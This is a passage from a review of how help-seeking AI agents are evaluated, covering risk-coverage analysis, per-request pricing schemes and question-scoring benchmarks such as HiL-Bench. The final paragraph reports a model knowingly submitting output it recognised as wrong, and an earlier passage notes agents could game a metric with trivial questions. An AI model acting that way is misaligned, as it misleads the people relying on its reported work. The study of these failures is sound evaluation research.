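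Which methods rank highest often depends on which area under the curve is used to score them. Traub and colleagues compared 13 methods on six data sets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the data sets.

### Agents that finish the work before asking

Risk-coverage analysis is easiest to apply to agents that finish a task before deciding whether to hand the result to a person. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems this way on 750 clinical audits. Each audit asked a question about a patient's record, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the record, applied the medical rule and returned one of four verdicts (yes, no, too little data, or medically ambiguous), along with its confidence as a percentage. Any verdict with confidence below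 a set threshold would go to a clinician.

The threshold applies only to finished audits, so moving it can't change what the agent did. This let Chatrath and colleagues run each agent once and test every threshold on the saved results. They used half of the audits to measure ordering and choose a threshold, and the other half to check whether agent and clinician together would reach 76% success.

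The table gives their results for six of the systems. The AUGRC column is calculated from their accuracy and AUROC figures using Traub and colleagues' formula.

| System | Unaided success | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC | Audits sent to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 0.169 | 0.088 | 22.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 10.9% (did not qualify) |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 0.222 | 0.116 | 39.2% |
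| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 0.203 | 0.101 | 29.6% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 0.219 | 0.121 | 61.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 0.255 | 0.129 | 33.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 best show why this kind of analysis is useful. Their unaided success differs by only 0.3 points, so they would be tied in an ordinary league table. But Sonnet 5 is better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones, and GPT-5.4 would send clinicians a third more audits than Sonnet 5 to meet the same target.

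Ranking the systems by AURC alone would mostly have repeated their ranking by unaided success. Across the 16 systems, AURC had a correlation of −0.80 with unaided success, while AUROC had almost none (−0.12). AURC also puts GLM-5.2 slightly ahead of Opus 5, although the two are equally accurate and Opus 5 has the better ordering; AUGRC puts Opus 5 ahead. Each figure is based on only 375 audits, so a gap that small may be chance.

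Qwen-3.7-Plus has the best AUROC of all 16 systems, but the last column shows that it would send clinicians almost twice as many audits as MiniMax-M3, which is equally accurate. Agents tend to repeat the same few confidence values, and a threshold can't separate audits with equal confidence. Qwen's nearest available threshold overshot the target, reaching 87.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values and could meet the target only by sending every audit to a clinician. An area under a curve doesn't show this, so evaluators should mark the points that the agent can reach.

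GLM-5.2's estimated success was 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower confidence bound was 72.5%, so Chatrath and colleagues did not count the model as qualified.

Unlike the rest of the table, the last column also depends on a helper. No clinicians reviewed the audits, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time. They note that clinicians may do worse on the audits they receive, which are likely to be the hard ones.

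*GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of analysis to agents that move through a space to find an object. Across 300 navigation tasks, it gave each finished attempt an uncertainty score based on how the distance to the goal changed and whether the agent stalled or doubled back. With GPT-4o choosing the moves, AURC was 0.20, compared with 0.48 for random scores. Excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering, was only 0.0024.

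This near-perfect result is less impressive because the uncertainty score largely measures success itself. An attempt succeeded if the agent got within a metre of the target, and the score includes how much of the original distance remained at the end. The score is also available only after the attempt, which is too late to ask for help. The study is more useful for showing how task difficulty raises AURC. On the longest tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 16.7% of the time, and its AURC was 0.55 even though the ordering was within about 0.01 of perfect.

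*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) comes closer to what a help-seeking agent needs because it computes excess AURC on unfinished attempts, when a person could still step in. Its data come from 2,183 attempts at web tasks by five models.

### Requests in the middle of a task

A classifier that abstains usually does no more work on the case, but an agent that asks a question usually gets an answer and carries on, and it can still fail. Suppose the helper only supplies missing facts, and the cautious version then fails on 10 of the 50 tasks it asked about. Its success rate drops from 95% to 85%, but its coverage, selective risk and generalised risk stay the same. An agent could also lower its selective risk by asking a trivial question on every hard task. Evaluators therefore also need to report how often the agent fails after receiving help.

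Answers also change what the agent does next. If the coding agent learns the time zone at its second step, the rest of its work on the sales report will differ from a saved run without help. Chatrath and colleagues say that evaluators must then run or simulate the agent again under each rule for asking. Evaluators therefore need the helper and the extra runs that risk-coverage analysis was supposed to avoid.

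The saved run still shows what an agent that can ask would do up to its first request, provided that having the option doesn't change its behaviour. If its confidence never drops below the threshold, it finishes the task exactly as in the saved run. The evaluator can therefore still calculate coverage and both kinds of risk from saved runs, as long as they count whole tasks. They need new runs only to find the outcomes of tasks with a request.

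Measuring risk against coverage requires a single confidence score for each task. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers an agent's last, average and lowest confidence. The lowest is the natural choice, because an agent with a fixed threshold asks for help as soon as its confidence falls below that threshold. The average could stay high even if one low-confidence step ruined the task.

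Counting by step is much harder because someone must decide which steps were wrong. τ²-bench, a test in which agents talk to a simulated user, doesn't label steps as right or wrong, so *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) compares uncertainty over a whole conversation with whether the task failed. Evaluators also can't simply multiply the confidence of each step to get the confidence for the whole task, because that assumes errors are independent. If each of ten steps is right 90% of the time, all ten are right in about 35% of tasks when errors are independent, but in 90% when the errors all fall in the same tasks. The similarly titled *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that errors in real agent runs are linked from step to step.

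Research on systems other than agents also suggests choosing a confidence score that fits the failure it should predict. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) studied a program that identifies molecules by first predicting their structural features and then ranking candidates. Uncertainty about the individual features was a poor guide to whether the program found the right molecule, while uncertainty about the ranking was a better one. By analogy, a web agent's uncertainty about one click may be a poor guide to whether it will complete its task.

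In long runs of up to 50 steps with four models, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. A single risk-coverage curve for all steps could hide it too, so evaluators who count by step should plot early and late steps separately.

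## Putting a price on each request

Someone who wants a help-seeking agent has to pick one and run it at one threshold. Curves of success against help, or of risk against coverage, show the available trade-offs, but to choose among them the user must decide how bad an interruption is compared with a failed task. Two colleagues can look at the same curve and pick different agents without realizing that they disagree about the value of an engineer's time.

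The evaluator sets a price for each request for help, measured in completed tasks, and subtracts it from the agent's score every time the agent asks. The price states explicitly how much a request counts against task success, so readers who disagree with the resulting ranking can check whether they object to the price. This method also gives each agent a single score, which is necessary for a league table and which developers can train an agent to raise.

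### Success minus a price

The simplest form is

score = success rate − price × help rate

In the 100-task example, each version asks at most once per task, so the help rate is the share of tasks on which it asks. If an agent may ask several times per task, the evaluator uses the average number of requests per task instead. At a price of 0.3, the four versions score as follows.

| Version | Success rate | Help rate (trial-wise) | Charge for help | Score |
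|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Sparing | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Cautious | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Always ask | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The cautious version ranks first, and the version that always asks drops from first to third. If each request lowered the score by much more, the sparing version would rank above the cautious one.

At this price, a request that prevents a failure gains 0.7 of a task and a needless one loses 0.3. The sparing version's 18 useful requests and 2 needless ones add 18 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 12 tasks to the 60 it gets right alone. The cautious version's 35 useful requests and 15 needless ones add 20. A request placed at random prevents a failure 40% of the time and gains 0.1 on average, so always asking still beats never asking. At any price above 0.4, random requests would lower the score.

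The price also tells the agent when to ask. Suppose the agent has a probability f of failing a task alone, and the helper is always right. Acting alone is worth 1 − f on average and asking is worth 1 − price, so the agent should ask whenever f is greater than the price. If the helper is right only a fraction h of the time, the agent should ask when

h − price > 1 − f

At a price of 0.3 per request, an agent with a perfect helper should ask whenever its chance of failing is above 30%. If the helper is right 90% of the time, the threshold rises to 40%. An agent that estimates its own chances well can therefore work out the threshold without its makers having to search for one. An evaluator who announces the price in advance can see whether the agent uses it sensibly.

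### Charging for every step of help

In longer tasks, a helper may take over for some time, and a fixed penalty per request wouldn't reflect how long that lasts. YRC-Bench (Yield and Request Control), a 2025 benchmark from Danesh and colleagues, applies a penalty for each step the helper controls. At each step, a coordination policy decides whether a novice program or a more capable expert program controls a game character or robot arm. The policy can take control back from the expert, so it can reduce the total penalty by ending help early as well as by asking less often.

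Rewards differ from game to game, so a charge of one point could be trivial in one and ruinous in another. Danesh and colleagues therefore scale the charge to what the expert earns. They run the expert alone on the test tasks and divide its average total reward by its average number of steps, which gives R̄, its average reward per step. The score for a step is then

r = R − α × R̄

where R is the reward the environment gives for that step and α is a number from 0 to 1 that the user chooses. If the expert earns 10 points over 50 steps, R̄ is 0.2, and at α = 0.5 each step of help costs 0.1 points.

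As printed, the formula subtracts the charge at every step, including those on which the novice acts alone. That can't be the intention, because Danesh and colleagues describe the charge as the cost of querying the expert. They also point out that the total is about zero when α is 1 and the expert acts at every step. The second condition would be unnecessary if every step carried the charge. The sensible reading is that α × R̄ applies only to steps on which the expert is in control.

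Because users will want different values of α, the benchmark evaluates each policy at six values spaced evenly from 1/6 to 1 and plots the average total score against α. The area under that line is the policy's final score. To estimate the uncertainty in this score, the researchers repeatedly draw 256 of the 1,600 runs at each value of α and recompute the area.

For most agents, using six penalties is equivalent to choosing one. If a policy behaves the same way whatever the penalty α, its average score falls in a straight line as α rises, and the area under that line depends only on its height at the middle of the range. The range runs from 1/6 to 1, so its middle is 7/12, or about 0.58, and ranking such policies by area gives the same order as scoring them all at that single penalty. The full range matters only for a policy that changes how often it asks for help as α rises.

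Danesh and colleagues used the score to compare 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid worlds, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks. No method came first in more than three environments. One of the stronger methods asked for help at random at each step, with a probability tuned in advance. In several environments it beat methods based on the novice's confidence or on detecting unfamiliar situations. The random agent in the R2-VLA results is therefore a harder baseline to beat than it sounds.

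The researchers had to set each method's threshold without access to the expert or the test tasks, so they trained a deliberately weak novice and had the real novice act as its expert. Tuning the methods under the true test conditions instead improved scores only slightly in most environments, so poor tuning explains few of the weak results. But in 10 of the 19 environments, scores rose substantially when the researchers used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to fit a neural network directly to the test tasks with the expert present. No real agent could train that way, but the gap suggests that a single threshold on a confidence score is too simple a rule for deciding who should act.

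### Charging by what the answer gives away

YRC-Bench applies the same penalty to every step of help in a given environment. Questions to a person vary more in how much they help. A robot looking for a particular cup gets much less help from "Is this the one?" than from "Which way should I go?", and if both carry the same penalty, it will score best by asking for directions.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, set a separate penalty for each kind of question. Their simulated robot gets an order such as "Find a laptop" in a building with several laptops, only one of which is right. It can ask a program that knows the answer about the laptop's appearance, the room or region it is in, the route to it, or whether the one in view is correct. The Weighted Success Rate of a single task is

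success × exp(−sum of the penalties for all questions asked)

where success is 1 if the robot stops close enough to the right object and 0 otherwise. Each question therefore multiplies the value of a success by a fixed factor.

| Question | Penalty | Share of a success left after one question |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation ("Is this it?") | 0.103 | 0.90 |
| Region | 0.162 | 0.85 |
| Appearance | 0.182 | 0.83 |
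| Direction or route | 0.240 | 0.79 |

If the robot asks one region question and one route question and then finds the laptop, the penalties total 0.402, and the run counts as exp(−0.402), or 0.67, of a success.

A small language model rated how much each kind of cue (a colour, a room, a turning) would narrow the search, using five collections of navigation instructions and dialogues written by people. Zhao and colleagues converted these ratings into the four penalties. The penalties therefore measure how much an answer helps the robot, not how much effort it takes the person, who may have to get up and look before even saying "yes".

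Multiplying instead of subtracting also means that a failed task scores zero however many questions the robot asked. On a successful task, each repeated question lowers the score by less than the one before. The first route question lowers it by 0.21, but the tenth lowers it by only about 0.02, because little of the score is left by then. A robot that has already asked nine questions therefore has almost no reason to stop, though the person answering might well want it to.

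Raw and weighted success can rank agents very differently. Zhao and colleagues tested four earlier navigation agents on 500 tasks in two settings. In one, the agents could ask freely, and in the other they saw the penalties and a limited question budget, under the same rules as the researchers' own agent, TANDEM. The table is sorted by raw success, which means stopping within 1.5 metres of the object.

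| Agent | Asking | Questions per task | Success | Weighted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANDEM | Limited | 3.57 | 35.3% | 21.4% |
| GTA | Free | 8.25 | 26.7% | 6.4% |
| GTA | Limited | 3.44 | 26.0% | 15.9% |
| COIN | Free | 9.06 | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| MapGPT | Limited | 3.28 | 16.5% | 10.2% |
| MapGPT | Free | 8.87 | 15.9% | 3.6% |
| NavGPT | Free | 9.02 | 14.8% | 3.1% |
| NavGPT | Limited | 3.21 | 14.3% | 8.9% |
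| COIN | Limited | 2.61 | 13.0% | 9.2% |

GTA with free asking drops from second by raw success to sixth by weighted success, and COIN with limited asking rises from last to fourth. The limits cut GTA's questions by more than half but lowered its success by only 0.7 points, so most of its extra questions had achieved almost nothing, which can't be seen from a raw success rate alone.

The price changes the ranking much less among agents under the same rules. The four agents that asked freely keep the same order on both measures. Of the five under limits, only NavGPT and COIN change places, and they are so close on both measures that the swap may be due to chance. When Zhao and colleagues ran TANDEM with seven language models, the order was again the same on both measures, because a price changes a ranking only if the agents differ in how much they ask, and all seven versions asked between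 3.2 and 3.8 questions per task.

TANDEM's published results with questions turned off don't fit the formula. It succeeded on 20.0% of tasks, and with no penalties its weighted score should also be 20.0%, but the published score is 14.2%. The ratio is 0.71, the same as the formula gives for one appearance question and one region question. TANDEM received a full description of the object at the start of that test, so the researchers may have applied penalties for the description. If we apply the formula as written, asking raises TANDEM's weighted score from 20.0% to 21.4%, a gain of 1.4 points instead of 7.2. Under a looser definition of success, stopping within 3 metres, the version without questions would score higher, at 49.2% against 40.8%.

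### Ratios that hide a price

Some scores divide by the amount of help, which seems to avoid setting a price. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, studied a simulated household robot that assists one person over several days, with twelve chances to help per day. Their Clarification Utility divides the number of steps on which the robot helped correctly by the number of steps plus the number of questions:

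utility = correct steps / (steps + questions) = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

Each question counts as an extra step with no progress. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a different ratio, gain per question, which divides the improvement from being able to ask by the number of questions. The results below show both ratios for the 100-task example, with tasks in place of steps, beside the score at a price of 0.3.

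| Version | Success minus 0.3 per request | Successes / (tasks + requests) | Extra successes per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.60 | 0.60 | undefined |
| Sparing | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Cautious | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Always ask | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Both ratios rank the sparing version above the cautious one. Clarification Utility does so because it implicitly penalizes each request. The sparing version scores 78/120, or 0.65. Moving to the cautious version adds 17 successes and 30 requests, and because 17/30, or 0.57, is lower than 0.65, the score falls. The penalty for one more request, measured in successes, is therefore the agent's current score. An agent that scores 0.2 gains from any request with more than a 20% chance of preventing a failure, while one that scores 0.9 needs more than a 90% chance. It is hard to see why the same interruption should carry a larger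 penalty when it comes from a better robot.

He and colleagues reported the utility ratio and also plotted accuracy against the rate of asking for several ways of deciding when to ask. One method, which used a few worked examples in the prompt, reached high accuracy but asked the most questions. Two trained methods got strong accuracy with fewer questions. Another, which prompted the model to reason about its own uncertainty, had high utility on several of the later days even though its average accuracy was lower. Readers who saw only the utility might have chosen that method without realising how many more mistakes it made. He and colleagues acknowledge that their score penalises every question equally, whether it concerns the person's general intention or a detail of the task.

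Gain per question has no built-in price, but it also takes no account of how many useful questions an agent asks. An agent that made one useful request in the whole test and then stopped would score a perfect 1.0. To get from this ratio to a net benefit, the evaluator needs both a price and the number of requests:

net benefit = requests × (gain per request − price)

At 0.3, the sparing version gains 20 × 0.6 = 12 tasks and the cautious version gains 50 × 0.4 = 20, the same as before.

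Pu and colleagues made 285 incomplete tasks by deleting details from instructions that agents could otherwise follow, then ran agents on them to check whether the missing details mattered. They gave five language models, all since superseded, a tool for asking a simulated user questions. On 100 tasks that involved choosing among many software tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both solved 32 percentage points more with the tool than without it (counting a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded). Sonnet asked fewer questions, gaining 0.17 points per question compared with 0.07 for GPT-5.2. Asking fewer questions is clearly better when the gains are equal, so this comparison doesn't require a price per question.

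On a set of simulated office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model, 0.24 points, but it asked in only 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points overall. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs and gained 6.5 points overall, or 0.04 per question. Gemini is the better choice if each question carries a large penalty, and GPT-5.2 is better if the penalty is close to zero.

### Telling the agent how busy the user is

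The agent's instructions can also describe how much a request would disturb the user. Pu and colleagues added one of three notes to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. The first described a user sitting beside the agent, waiting to answer. The second described a user who was working on other things but available. The third described a very busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only if continuing without an answer would lead to a factual failure. The table shows the results over 300 runs. The gain is the increase in the average share of checkpoints the agent passed per task, compared with 39.3% without a user.

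| Note about the user | Questions asked | Gain from asking (points) | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
| Waiting beside the agent | 266 | 25.6 | 0.09 |
| Working but available | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 |
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

The agent asked less than half as often when it believed the user was very busy as when it believed they were waiting. It was also roughly right about when to ask fewer questions. It asked 0.99 questions per run when the missing detail was essential and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the detail didn't matter and the user was busy.

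Pu and colleagues conclude that the gain per question rises with the value of the user's time. That holds across the three notes, but the agent did just as well per question with no note. Compared with no note, the busy-executive note reduced questions by a third and progress by 6.6 points, or about 0.11 points for each question avoided. The note about a waiting user added 80 questions and only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 points per added question. Anyone weighing questions against a price needs these differences between settings, because the average gain per question for a whole run can be high even when the last few dozen questions added little.

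The notes contain no numbers, so the experiment can't show whether the agent asked as often as it should have. Pu and colleagues say they assign no penalty for using the user's time and leave that to later work.

### Answers that pay off later

The scores so far weigh a request's penalty against its benefit within one task, but an answer can also help with later tasks. A travel agent program that learns its user wants an aisle seat can use that on every later flight. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, give the example of a preference that carries a penalty of 0.15 to ask about and improves each task that uses it by 0.05. Within any single task, asking produces a net loss of 0.10, but after four uses there is a net gain of 0.05.

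Their score, net utility, adds up the value of a whole series of tasks for one user and subtracts two separate costs:

net utility = total task utility − 0.5 × asking cost − 0.25 × disclosure risk

Each preference has its own asking cost, which represents the user's effort. The disclosure risk depends on how sensitive the answer is. A user who refuses to answer has still had to read the question, so a refusal incurs the asking cost but no disclosure risk. Because the two are separate, a quick question about a private matter can still have a high cost.

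The test used 180 synthetic users, each with 27 preferences, about half of them unknown to the agent at the start. Each task was worth between 0 and 1, and the table covers the first ten tasks.

| When the agent asks | Questions per user | Total task utility | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| If the answer pays for itself on the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| If the answer should pay for itself over later tasks | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
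| About whatever a language model thinks most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
| About everything it may ask | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |

Asking about everything gives the highest task utility but the lowest net utility, well below that of never asking. The policy that looks ahead has the highest net utility, but it leads the policy that considers only the current task by just 0.09, a difference that was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

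The length of the test matters as well as the penalty for each question, because the user answers a question once but benefits from the answer repeatedly. Among users with at least one preference worth asking about only if the answer would be reused, letting a language model pick the questions scored worse than never asking over ten tasks (5.73 against 6.29) but better over twenty (12.82 against 12.44), with the same penalty per question. If an agent will work with the same user for a year, testing it on single tasks in effect sets the penalty too high.

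Wang and colleagues assigned these costs when they built the benchmark, and they acknowledge that the cost model only approximates how annoying real users may find questions. Like the penalties for the navigation robot, the costs aren't based on measurements of people's time or annoyance.

### When one person answers several agents

A fixed price also assumes that a request burdens the person equally whatever else they are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, published in October 2026 by Wang and colleagues (a different group, who supplied the sales-report example), models one person who looks after several agents, each with a task that is missing a detail. In each period, an agent can search old records for the detail or do work that doesn't depend on it, and the agent may also have a question waiting. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each.

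The model has four charges:

- a delay charge for every period in which a task is unfinished, higher for urgent tasks;
- a search charge each time an agent looks through the records;
- an interruption charge for each question an agent sends;
- an answering charge for each question the person answers.

The total cost is the sum of all four. If an agent finds the detail it asked for before the person replies, it withdraws the question and avoids the answering charge, but it has already interrupted the person.

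Charging separately for interruption, delay and answering shows how each affects when an agent should ask. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has no other work left. There is a 60% chance that the detail is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. Delay and answering each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. If an interruption costs up to 1.5, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If it costs 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it costs 8, after three. A single price per request couldn't distinguish these cases from ones where the answer takes a long time.

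The model also shows that a better arrangement can involve more questions. Suppose a search would settle whether the detail is in the records, with an even chance that it is. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if that fails, so the person answers half the time. If the agent still has independent work to do, it should ask immediately and do that work while it waits, and the person then answers 75% of the time. Allowing the agent to withdraw questions has a similar effect in this example. The lowest achievable cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55, while the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against judging an agent only by how few questions it asks people. Any score that penalizes only requests would rate the lower-cost arrangement as worse.

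With several agents, the cost of a question depends on the others in the queue. In another example, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives whose answer only the person knows, they should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and the person will be free for the third task sooner. The right order changes even though A and B haven't, so no fixed priority for each question can always give the right order.

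Calculating the best plan exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. The researchers' Pairwise Coordination Policy solves the problem for each task alone and for each pair, then adds the extra cost of sharing one person for every pair. If both tasks in a pair need an answer from the person and neither has other work left, that extra cost is the smaller delay charge times the average wait for the person. With delay charges of 4 and 1 and a person available half the time, the average wait is 2, so the extra cost is 1 × 2 = 2.

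Wang and colleagues tested the method on 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks, small enough to compare with the true minimum cost.

| Rule | Average cost above the minimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method, but treating each task as if it had its own person | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |

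With so few tasks, most of the saving comes from sensibly weighing search against asking for each task, and charging for use of the shared person adds only about one percentage point. The average saving from adding that charge grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. The cost of always asking depended mainly on the person's availability. It was 6.3% above the minimum when the person was always available and 60.1% above it when they were available a quarter of the time.

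The researchers also ran a case study in which language-model agents (gpt-6.1-sol, through OpenAI's Codex) chose suppliers for purchases whose delivery deadline was missing. A script played the person. Tasks ran four at a time, with ten sets in each setting. The table gives the average total cost.

| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Each task alone | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
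|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The agents chose the right supplier all 640 times, so every rule had a success rate of 100%. The differences in cost came entirely from when the agents searched, worked and asked. A score based on success and the number of requests would have left out the delays, which make up most of the cost when the person is rarely available.

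The case study is small, however. In the last row, the pairwise policy saved an average of 11.2% over treating each task alone, but the saving varied so much between the ten sets (a standard deviation of 27.2%) that the average alone is weak evidence. When run on the same decisions, the model predicts an average saving of 9.4%, which is stronger evidence.

A full set of charges also requires more estimates. When the researchers gave their method wrong values for the person's availability or for the chance that a search would succeed, its average excess cost stayed below 1%, but the worst case was about 10%. The model also assumes that every answer is correct and that no agent acts on a guess, so it has no charge for a wrong result, the one cost that success minus a price does include. To score the coding agent that picks Coordinated Universal Time and carries on, an evaluator would have to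 add a charge for redoing the report.

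## Scoring the questions themselves

On every score described so far, an agent that guesses the right time zone for the sales report does at least as well as one that asks. The guess doesn't raise the help rate, counts towards coverage and incurs no penalty.

A long test corrects for some of this, because an agent that guesses between two equally likely time zones will be wrong half the time. Length doesn't help if most of the hidden answers are the obvious defaults. Even an accurate success rate can't show why an agent failed. It may have failed to notice that information was missing, asked a vague question, or asked a good one and ignored the answer. The evaluator has to score the questions to tell these failures apart.

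### A benchmark with planted gaps

In April 2026, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the data and evaluation company Scale AI released HiL-Bench, which does this with 300 tasks. Half are changes to real software projects, and half are questions that the agent must answer by writing a database query. Annotators planted three to five blockers in each task, 1,131 in total. A blocker is a gap or contradiction that the agent can't resolve without asking.

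About 42% of the blockers are missing facts. One task is to count "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about countries in the Middle East, a region people define differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for figures on northern California schools that names southern ones.

Most of the blockers become apparent only once the agent starts looking through the code or the database. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and a way to ask questions, but no access to the databases, it found 11% of the blockers, compared with 63% when it had access.

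Each blocker needs one exact answer, which must not appear anywhere the agent can look or give away the answer to another blocker. It must also be hard to guess, so the researchers ruled out common defaults such as three retries or port 8080. They then checked that the reference models passed each finished task no more than 5% of the time without a helper, and that at least one model passed about 90% of the time when given all the answers.

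These checks remove most of the lucky guesses that motivated the benchmark. An agent that guesses on HiL-Bench will nearly always fail, so even a plain success rate penalises it. The question scores add partial credit for finding some of the blockers and a penalty for needless questions.

The helper runs on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model that Scale AI keeps fixed so that results stay comparable. It compares each question with the list of registered blockers and returns the stored answer if the question targets one, or "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. It rejects questions that are too broad, and it answers a question about two blockers as if it were about only one.

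According to human labels, 97% of the questions the judge accepted were valid, and it accepted 91% of the valid ones. If the judge's errors are independent, an agent that asks one valid question about each of four blockers will get all four answers only 69% of the time (0.91⁴). The agent can rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection still counts against it.

### Question precision, blocker recall and Ask-F1

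Two ratios describe an agent's questions:

question precision = questions that address a blocker / all questions asked

blocker recall = blockers that some question resolves / all blockers

Either is easy to maximise alone. An agent can get perfect precision by asking one safe question, and high recall by asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine them in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either ratio is low:

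Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the paper's example, a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.08 / 0.88, which is 14.5%, whereas the ordinary average of recall and precision would be 44%.

An agent that asked a single good question on the same task would have 100% precision and 20% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 33%. It would score more than twice as high as the agent that asked 50 questions, although it would find one blocker instead of four.

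The 100-task example works the same way if each of the 40 tasks the agent would fail without help has one blocker and the other 60 have none.

| Version | Questions | Questions on a blocker | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0% (by convention) |
| Sparing | 20 | 18 | 90% | 45% | 60.0% |
| Cautious | 50 | 35 | 70% | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| Always ask | 100 | 40 | 40% | 100% | 57.1% |

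The cautious version scores highest by a wide margin, but the version that always asks comes within three points of the sparing version. Excessive questions lower the harmonic mean sharply only when they far outnumber the blockers, as in the 50-question case.

Ask-F1 also contains a hidden price. If every useful question resolves a different blocker, the formula simplifies to

Ask-F1 = 2 × useful questions / (all questions + all blockers)

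One more question raises Ask-F1 on average if its chance of resolving a new blocker is more than half the current score. An agent scoring 0.3 gains from any question with more than a 15% chance, while one scoring 0.8 needs more than 40%. A wasted question lowers the score more for a better agent, as it does with He and colleagues' Clarification Utility.

As written, the formula also rewards repetition, because it counts every question that addresses a blocker as useful, even if an earlier question already resolved that blocker. If a task has four blockers and an agent asks one good question and three useless ones, precision, recall and Ask-F1 are all 25%. If the agent then repeats the good question eight times, precision rises to 9/12 and Ask-F1 to 37.5%. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *CONTRA*, a method for choosing which questions a coding agent should ask. They count a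 question as useful only if it matches something no earlier question covered.

They also include 80 fully specified tasks, where any question lowers precision. HiL-Bench has no such tasks in its scored set, so it can't measure whether an agent asks needless questions when the request is already clear.

### Results on HiL-Bench

The four models Trinh and colleagues first tested solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 64–88% of the software tasks when given all the answers at the start. These figures are pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three runs. When the models had to decide for themselves what to ask, the best results were only 38% for database tasks and 12% for software tasks, according to the paper's text. The paper's fullest table has slightly different figures for the same models, but the results below come from it because it also covers newer models.

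| Model | Database: pass@3 | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Software: pass@3 | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5% | 55% | 14% | 22% | 2% | 57% | 24% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 54% | 23% | 32% | 1% | 52% | 27% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 36% | 59% | 44% | 5% | 48% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 54% | 61% | 57% | 9% | 26% | 35% | 30% |
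| GLM-5.1 | 33% | 21% | 55% | 31% | 9% | 30% | 27% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 43% | 63% | 51% | 15% | 27% | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 69% | 52% | 59% | 32% | 43% | 55% | 48% |

The two ratios separate failures that look alike in the pass rate. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged only about one question per database task. More than half of its questions were good, but it missed most of the blockers. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6 questions per database task and found many more blockers, but nearly two thirds of its questions were off target.

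Trinh and colleagues also had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and never noticed that they were missing information. By contrast, when Claude Opus 4.6 ran without the asking tool, it recognised that its output was wrong and submitted it anyway in 45% of the database failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up.

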